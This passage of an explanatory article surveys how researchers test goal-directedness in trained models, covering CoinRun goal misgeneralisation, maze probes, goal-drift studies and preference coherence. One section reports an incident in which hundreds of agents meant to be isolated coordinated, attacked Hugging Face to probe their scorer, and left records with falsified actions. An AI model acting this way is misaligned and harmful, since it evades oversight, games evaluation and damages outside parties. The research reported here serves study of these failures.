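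This reply succeeds against a strong version of the charge. Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing. But they also accept that a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes can't credibly claim to be an Olympic-level runner. So poor performance can be evidence, even when it isn't proof. The numbered argument still holds, because it claims only that incoherence doesn't settle whether a system has a goal.

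Other sceptics don't rely on incoherence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Pointing out that people are inconsistent doesn't rebut this argument.

### The disc that wants nothing

Efficient movement isn't enough to show that something has a goal. Babies attribute goals to discs and boxes that move efficiently on a screen, but these shapes have none. This is the strongest objection to judging machines by efficiency, even though fairness seems to require it if we judge people that way. Coherent choices aren't enough either, since an animator could easily draw a disc that always chose red over blue and blue over green.

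The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances we can take to predict what something will do. With an alarm clock, we can work from its physics or, more easily, from what its designer built it to do. With a chess program, we usually do best to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires.

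Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a general version of this view, interpretationism, on which a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that even very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

The disc does not have a goal by Dennett's test. The babies predict that it will go straight to its target once the barrier is gone, but in half of the test films it still jumps. It also would not react to a new obstacle, such as a strip of tape stuck across the screen, because it only follows the path the animator drew.

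A computer game character that finds its way round any wall the player builds is different, because we can predict its movements in thousands of new situations by assuming that it is heading for its target. Dennett's view implies that it has a goal, though a very simple one. The objection from animated shapes therefore shows that a few seconds of efficient movement are not enough for having a goal, but it leaves open whether efficient behaviour over a wide range of situations is enough.

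Critics reply that a system can behave as if it had a goal without having one. One delivery robot might have a map and an address, and work out the shortest route. Another might have a list of instructions, one for every arrangement of streets and roadworks that its makers could think of. The two would behave identically in every situation on the list, but only the robot with the map seems to be guided by its destination. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a similar example, a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

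A defender of Dennett can answer that the two robots would behave differently in a situation that isn't on the list. This is a good answer in practice, because no list could cover every street in every condition. But it fails if we imagine that the list is complete, and people who share Block's intuition will still say that the second robot isn't trying to get anywhere.

With real machines, we can look for the causes directly. If an engineer changes the stored address and the robot plans an efficient route to the new one, the address was guiding it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise look at internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. But a model can represent an outcome, such as arriving in Paris, without having it as a goal.

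Nothing inside a trained model is labelled as its goal, so researchers first have to work out which internal states to look at. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that trains a classifier on the internal states of systems that are supposed to be goal-directed and of others that are not, in the hope that it will also work on new systems. But someone has to sort those examples first, and if they sort them by how the systems behave, any mistakes in the behavioural test will carry over to the internal one.

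## Trained models tested for efficient pursuit of a goal

In the infant experiments, a baby watches a disc or a hand move. Researchers can test a trained model in much the same way, by watching the model move in place of the disc. They can also give the model harder tests than the disc, because it chooses its moves as it goes and can respond to a wall or target that they have just moved.

To adapt the detour test for a trained model, researchers remove an obstacle and see whether the model stops taking the detour. To adapt the object-swap test, they move the target. A model that was pursuing the target should follow it, whereas one that had learned only a route or a location should go where it always went.

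### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test with a moved target uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. Only the coin brought reward, and during training it was always at the far right, next to a wall.

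The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

Nobody could have predicted this from the training levels, where running to the right and going for the coin look the same. The agent might also have been heading for the wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time.

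The system's internals suggested a different goal. Agents of this kind include a "critic", a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall and did not noticeably change when the agent saw the coin. An engineer who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

By Csibra's definition, moving right isn't a goal, because the movement serves no further end. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would explain the agent's behaviour just as well. Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment is a better example. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze often requires moving away from it for a while, so a simple habit of going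 up and right would often fail.

Langosco and colleagues formally separate goals from habits with a method related to inverse planning. They compare how probable a path is if an agent is seeking some reward with how probable it is if a "device" is following a fixed set of responses. Among sample paths in a small grid, one that led efficiently to the target's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while one that got stuck when the starting point changed had a 7% probability. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes unworkable in larger environments, and they did not apply it to the CoinRun agent.

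### Varied training and a fair baseline

More varied training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to pursue them wherever they were. The maze agent also improved as the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger area, but it kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

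These experiments need a baseline, because an agent running right will pick up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent did not seek out the relocated coin. It got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

The same work reports that an agent trained with another method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, did pursue the coin. That agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, though without reward information, so its success doesn't show that an agent could work out the right goal from the original levels alone.

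### A language model in a maze

Researchers can tell a language model its goal directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a series of grids written as text. The text showed every wall, the model's position and the goal square. Each turn, the model chose to move up, down, left or right, and then received the updated grid.

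The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from open floor to a full maze. They made ten grids of each kind and ran the model ten times on each. They scored a move as optimal if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

On grids with no walls, 100% of the model's moves were optimal, so it made no needless detours, just as the babies expected of the disc when nothing was in its way. This is an easy test, though, since on an open grid two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal. In full mazes, 67% of its moves were optimal. The share of optimal moves also fell as grids got larger, from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids.

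These failures look more like a lack of skill than a lack of a goal, since people also take more wrong turns in bigger mazes. A model that had only learned to head in a particular direction would do well on some layouts and badly on their mirror images. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by rotating and reflecting the grids, exchanging rows with columns, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how often the model succeeded or how many of its moves were optimal (smallest p = 0.18). These null results don't rule out a bias towards particular layouts, but they come from 300 pairs of grids and the measured effects were small, so any bias is probably slight.

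The model did much worse when fog hid the parts of the grid it had not yet come close to. It ran into walls, backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far more capable model, also made the last two mistakes. Arghal and colleagues left the foggy grids out of their main experiments because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or the goal.

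### A key without a door

Another set of grids is closer to the detour test. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time, and nearly 99% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless.

The model still collected the key in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% headed towards the key. Fetching the key made sense only as a way of opening the door, so this behaviour resembles a disc that keeps jumping after the barrier has gone. An observer who judged by efficiency would count those trips as evidence that the model was not just trying to reach the goal square.

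Most of the evidence still favours that idea. The model left the key alone in 83% of runs, and about 97% of its moves were optimal. It made so few mistakes that the 75% describes only a small share of its behaviour. That figure should also be compared with chance, since a random step on an open grid leads closer to any given square up to half the time.

In another version, the grid had two equally short routes with a key on one of them, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Since the routes were the same length, this wasn't inefficient. A person who didn't quite trust the map might also pick up a key if it was on the way. To be sure that the key attracted the model, we would need to know how often it chose the same route with no key there.

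Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how keys and doors work, emphasized that the model had to pick up the key before it could open a door, and included a sample grid with both. A version of the experiment that never mentioned doors would help separate the two explanations.

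The cause is easier to trace in reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and the agent never had a reason to stop collecting them. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

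### Reading the model's map

A wrong move by the model might be sensible if the model represents the grid inaccurately, just as a driver with an outdated map may turn into a closed road while trying to get home. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to find out how the model represented the grid.

They recorded activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, just before the model began to reason about its move. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what each square contained. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It was imprecise about walls, but usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions.

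The researchers worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
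| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| No walls | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| Full maze | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the five sizes, 58% of the mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The 58% is less impressive than it sounds because, with only four possible moves, some mistakes would be optimal on almost any map. It needs to be compared with the result for maps decoded from unrelated grids. The real grid also predicted the model's moves at least slightly better than the decoded map did at every size. Moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were often right on the real grid (87% of them on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest), so the model must have been using information that the probe missed.

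The researchers attribute this to the probe having to give a single position for the model and another for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves. But with more candidates, any move is also more likely to fit one of them.

They also had some success in reading the model's plans. After the model had finished reasoning, a second kind of probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions of the next five moves were better when the probe used activations recorded before the reasoning. It got all five right only 7% of the time, but guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves.

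### Changing what is inside

Arghal and colleagues also used activation patching to try to change where the model represented the goal or itself as being. They copied activations from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else and pasted them into the current run. They chose pairs of grids that called for different moves, so a successful patch should have changed what the model did.

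A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. It always changed when they patched all the layers at once, but this shows little, because replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid.

The probes show that the model holds information about where the goal is, but nobody has yet found the information that guides its actions. Arghal and colleagues suspect it is spread across many layers. They tested only three layers individually, and only on the smallest grids.

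Whatever steers the model, the goal came from the prompt, which also included a request for "the least amount of steps possible". The goal can still be real, just as a taxi driver has a real destination when a passenger chooses it. But the experiment tests whether the model can pursue a goal efficiently on request. Repeating the experiment on the same grids without the request for the fewest steps would test whether the model avoids needless detours without being asked.

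### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The share of optimal moves depends on how hard the maze is, so it can't easily be compared between tasks. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a more general measure based on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. They start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues those values than by guessing at random. For a single choice, the score is:

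MEG = the highest average, over all β, of log P(action | goal, β) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. As in inverse planning, β is the agent's sensitivity to what it gains or loses. The calculation uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to get a high score. For a series of choices, the total is the sum of the scores for each choice.

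MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side at random. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8:

average log probability with the goal = 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

average log probability when guessing = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69

MEG ≈ −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how strongly the cheese affects the mouse's choices, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse is seeking it or avoiding it.

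The researchers tested the measure on a small grid where wind sometimes pushes an agent towards a cliff. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for falling off the cliff, and lost 1 for every other step, so shorter routes were better. As the researchers made the agent's moves more random, the measure fell towards zero.

Enlarging the target area, which made the goal easier, also lowered the score, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Many ways of moving will reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal, much as a straight approach to a lone object is weak evidence.

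MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. If the utility function can refer to the actions themselves, any system that always responds in the same way gets the highest possible score, just as the swinging gate maximises a utility function invented to fit its swings. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore reveal little. They avoid this problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal, much as Csibra leaves out movements.

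The score also depends on the situations in which it is measured. The CoinRun agent would score highly for seeking the coin on its training levels, because that goal predicts nearly everything it does there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be those that still predict behaviour after the situation changes, but they leave this to future work.

### Allowing for ability

Suppose two people try to pick the taller of two trees, and both get it wrong. One has poor eyesight and looked as carefully as he could, while the other sees well but barely glanced at the trees. Only the second could have done better by trying harder.

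Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this distinction by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

GD stands for goal-directedness, and each result is an average over many attempts. For example, a model stacking blocks might build a 17 cm tower. It would have reached 15 cm by choosing blocks at random, and could have reached 18 cm given how well it measures. Its GD is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less able model that also reached 17 cm, but could go no higher, would score 1.

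Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models such tasks in text. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without knowing their heights. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. They also asked the model just to estimate the height of one block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that well throughout.

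The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only had to state the best division. In another, it had to build the towers while the researchers replaced some of its actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. In the last task, the researchers also hid the blocks' heights.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the data are consistent with their having made full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, too close to show which block was taller when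 the measurement error was about a centimetre.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the clearest gap between ability and goal-directedness. They were almost perfect at building towers when asked to, but did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. Long conversations don't seem to explain such drops, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

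The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by making a half-built tower collapse and seeing whether the model started again, and the order was similar, except among the Gemini models. They regard this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the tests involved stacking or measuring blocks, so it is too early to say whether the order would hold for booking flights or writing software.

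Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it would have achieved by using its abilities fully.

A model may score low because its developers trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly. Stopping after one measurement could then be an efficient compromise between accuracy and speed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that people and animals make similar compromises, for example to save energy. GD therefore measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

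The models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers had to leave out models trained to reason at length, because these often made up the environment's responses. The scores are therefore a poor guide to newer models, though researchers could use the same method to test newer models.

### Can goal-directedness be measured?

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, argue that formulas like MEG give odd results in unusual cases. In one example, similar to the maze with no cheese, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wanders does as well as one trying to reach the hole.

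MacDermott and colleagues answer this by proving that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so neither mouse would count as seeking the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how we describe the goal, and they are right, because a mouse that wanted to arrive quickly could affect how soon it got there. But this is a reason to state the goal precisely before measuring, as MacDermott and colleagues did when they penalized each step on the cliff grid.

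Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice is harder to answer. If both mice want the same piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. They point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The grid and block experiments avoid this problem because each involves a single agent, but many real uses of AI systems involve several agents or people.

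They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the settings fixed by training. The classifier did no better than chance. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, which is a good reason to expect that a probe trained on one model won't work on another. But this isn't evidence against Arghal and colleagues' probes, which read the changing activations of a single model and did better than chance.

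Another objection is that a goal may not be entirely inside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. But experimenters can separate the two by offering something yellow that isn't cheese. Langosco and colleagues did much the same with an agent they had trained to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent evidently followed colour more than shape, and the researchers learned this without settling what it represented.

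### What watching can't reveal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent's behaviour is guided by a world model, an internal picture of how its surroundings work. They then derive mathematical bounds on how the agent will behave in environments where nobody has seen it act. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone could predict from behaviour alone.

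CoinRun shows why such a limit must exist, since we could never learn from watching more training levels whether the agent was seeking the coin or just running right. An agent's representation of its surroundings may also be wrong in ways that don't affect its behavior until the surroundings change.

Researchers can move the coin or take away the door instead of just watching the agent. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal. But the result assumes that the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and copes perfectly with new environments. GPT-OSS-20B could see the whole grid, but many of its moves in large mazes were not optimal.

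Experiments also don't remove the limit that Bellot and colleagues describe. After moving the coin, researchers know what the agent does in that situation, but they still have to predict what it will do in the next one. Babies watching a disc face the same problem when the barrier disappears, and they predict its path by assuming that it will move efficiently to the same place. The CoinRun agent shows that, with a trained model, the assumption of efficiency can be right while the guess about the place is wrong.

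## Trained models when the route is blocked or the context changes

When a railway cancels a train, one passenger takes a bus to the same town, another keeps trying to buy the same ticket, and a third goes home. The first passenger gives the clearest evidence of where she was going, because she finds another way to get there. The second is persistent but does not show equifinality, which means reaching the same goal by different means.

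Language-model agents face similar problems when they use software tools for long tasks, such as searching a database or editing a file. *Agent Planning Benchmark*, a 2026 test of how models plan, sorts their responses to a broken tool in much the same way. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3VL-235B switched to a suitable substitute in more than 77% of cases, compared with fewer than 45% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they didn't switch to one, GPT-4o tended to do something different, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to retry the broken tool.

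### Finding another way

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, blocked routes that had already worked. They started with tasks GPT-5.5 could complete by typing commands into a computer, and looked for a condition each solution depended on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. They then made that condition false without changing the instructions or the test of success. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find a new one.

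Seven models tried each version five times. These are their success rates on the first of three sets, which had 140 pairs of tasks:

| Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

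On the first set, success fell on average from 84.1% to 53.4%. It also fell on the other two, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. But the models still showed a good deal of equifinality, completing about half of the changed tasks in the first set, nearly always after running into the change.

To test whether the changed tasks were simply harder, Singh and colleagues told the models what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered 72% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss seems to come from having to discover the change during the task.

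Models that noticed something was wrong did not always change their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. GPT-5.5 classified these responses and helped select the tasks, so the comparison may be biased in its favour.

Training on varied surroundings helped, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Ordinary training raised a small model's success from 36% to 57% on the original tasks, but only from 7% to 11% on the tasks with changed surroundings. When half of the training tasks had changed surroundings, the model's success on new tasks with changed surroundings rose to 28%, with almost no loss on the original tasks.

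### Long detours and dead ends

Longer detours are harder to complete. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), GPT-5.4 succeeded about 30% of the time when the researchers blocked some of the routes to an answer, but just over 10% when they left only the longest one open. The model may have kept pursuing the goal and still failed more often, because a longer route has more steps to get wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete three steps in a row 51% of the time, but ten steps only 11%.

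In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave models 830 questions, each with at least two separate solutions, and disabled the first one a model tried. All the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had trouble finding another. When the researchers disabled every solution, some models recognised this, while others kept trying until they ran out of turns. Such persistence is poor evidence of efficient pursuit, because an efficient agent stops when further effort can't achieve anything.

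The persistence may come from the surrounding software rather than the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a Google add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what went wrong. An observer who sees three attempts should therefore check whether the software prompted them.

### Keeping an assigned goal

An agent can also get past every obstacle and still end up pursuing a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. They then used news articles and emails from staff and investors to pressure the models towards the other goal, without ever ordering them to switch.

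The researchers measured how much this pressure reduced the proportion of its budget that an agent put into suitable shares. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the emissions goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly. A human fund manager might also reconsider after many emails from unhappy investors, so some of the drift under the simpler instructions may have come from a reasonable guess about what the fund wanted.

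Those models date from 2024, and newer ones drift much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the profit goal with strongly worded instructions in *Inherited Goal Drift*. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading under pressure.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A model that continues its predecessor's trades may be following a pattern rather than pursuing a new goal, as Arike and colleagues suspected of the older models.

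In another experiment, agents were told to minimise emissions for a while and then return to maximising profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch, most put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. But the new purchases suggest that the models had the right goal and neglected one way of pursuing it.

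These results come from ten runs per experiment in one simulated fund. The researchers also tested a hospital emergency room scenario, with five runs per experiment, and found that the effect of inheriting another model's history depended heavily on the setting.

### The aim of several hundred agents

The researchers in these experiments knew which goal they had assigned, but after an incident in July 2026, investigators had to infer the agents' goals from what they did. Agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them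 joined the attack.

The investigators judged that the agents' main goal was to understand the scorer, the program that marked their work, and that stealing solutions was secondary. Part of their case rests on efficiency. Many agents were already sure their tasks were impossible, and the group had a way to produce the answers it was supposed to submit, so more solutions would have been of little use. But the agents believed the scorer would reject improperly obtained answers, which gave them a reason to find out how it worked.

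The agents were wrong to believe there was such a check. OpenAI had not included one, so those answers would have passed. An observer who considered only the real situation would see the attack as a needless detour. It makes sense only given what the agents believed, which the investigators learned from about 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

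Equifinality and persistence also support the judgement. Over several days, groups of agents tried different approaches to the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of them. The judgement did not require establishing that the agents' preferences were coherent.

Other goals fit much of the same evidence:

- **Getting a passing score.** Understanding the scorer would then be a means to this end. A reader of a post about the incident from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests something similar, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task.
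- **Helping other agents.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and the investigators report a general inclination to help peers. But other agents deliberately recruited those with little left to lose, which makes the sacrifice less impressive.
- **Doing as asked.** Some agents handed out work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from a single coordinator.

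A researcher could distinguish between these goals by convincing an agent that the scorer would accept the answer it already had. An agent that wanted only a passing score should submit the answer and stop. One that wanted to help should also tell the others, and one that wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake should keep investigating. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they couldn't run a test like this on it.

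They also relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and they describe those systems as often unreliable. About 7% of the agents' records contained some falsified actions, though all the cases they found were small tests. The agents discussed cheating openly and made little apparent effort to disguise their thoughts, which probably makes their written reasoning more trustworthy, but a stated reason may still not be what caused an action.

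### Do models' preferences form a ranking?

Testing whether preferences are coherent requires comparing many choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. These are stated preferences, since the models only gave answers and did not act to bring the outcomes about.

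The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome's utility varies around an average, μ, with variance σ²:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's utility averages 1, y's averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict the answers, the closer the preferences are to a single ranking.

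Larger models came closer. Mazeika and colleagues also counted circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility method with seven newer models and four topics, and the utilities predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back.

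That is strong evidence of order in the answers, but the method hides position bias. The researchers showed each pair both ways round and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent between them.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by changing what the options contained. If a model prefers a small improvement in public health to a new park, it should also prefer a large improvement to the same park. They took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one:

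| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one in both conditions. This suggests that coherence does not always grow with size.

The percentages are harder to interpret. One slight dip among the seven versions is enough to fail, so a model with a fairly sensible ranking could score badly. A model that always chose the first option would pass every comparison, because its choices would stay at 50% throughout. These results may also be compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' results, since a model could rank very different outcomes consistently and still misrank similar versions of the same outcome.

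### Small changes in the question

Order and wording can affect models' answers even when the subject stays the same. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) asked models to rate moral statements from 1 to 7, and their ratings differed significantly between versions of the instructions (p = 0.022). To reduce this bias, the paper reversed the scale in some versions and averaged the results. The average may show a model's general leaning, but someone who asks only once still needs to know how the wording affects the answer.

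Some changes of wording give a model a good reason to answer differently. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), models could choose one of a dilemma's two original options or one of two alternatives. All 12 models chose the alternatives less often when the researchers removed instructions to consider ethics, practicality and resolving the conflict. A person might also choose differently after being told what to consider, so this result doesn't show that the models' preferences contradict one another.

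A stricter test changes the description but not the outcome. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes such questions, one of which reframes a treatment programme that saves 100 people. If a model's choice changes there, no new facts justify the change.

### From saying to doing

Stated preferences don't always guide action, so to find out what a model pursues, researchers have to look at choices that affect its actions. Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but they were still only answering questions about hypothetical choices.

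*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a similar attempt by Zhou and Ackerman to use models' preferences to get better work out of them, which had no reliable effect. It also cites a study that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences, meaning the preferences shown by what they choose to do.

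The failed incentives are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that already works as hard as it can on every task can't improve, whatever it prefers. Having the model choose between two tasks would be a fairer test, because it could do only one of them.

### Consistent and random mistakes

A model's mistakes can also show whether it is pursuing a goal other than the intended one. If it keeps making the same mistake, it may have the wrong goal, or just a mistaken belief. If its mistakes differ every time, they are unlikely to serve any one goal.

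Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving a model the same task at least 30 times:

error = bias² + variance

random share = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose one archer's arrows land 3 cm to the left on average, with a variance of 1. Her mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, or 9 + 1 = 10, and 10% of it is random. Another archer has a bias of 1 cm and a variance of 3, so her error is 4, but 75% of it is random. So a high random share of error doesn't mean that a model performs badly.

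The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming and other tasks. The random share was larger when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger models in the Qwen3 family had a smaller random share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or grew with model size, though that trend was noisy.

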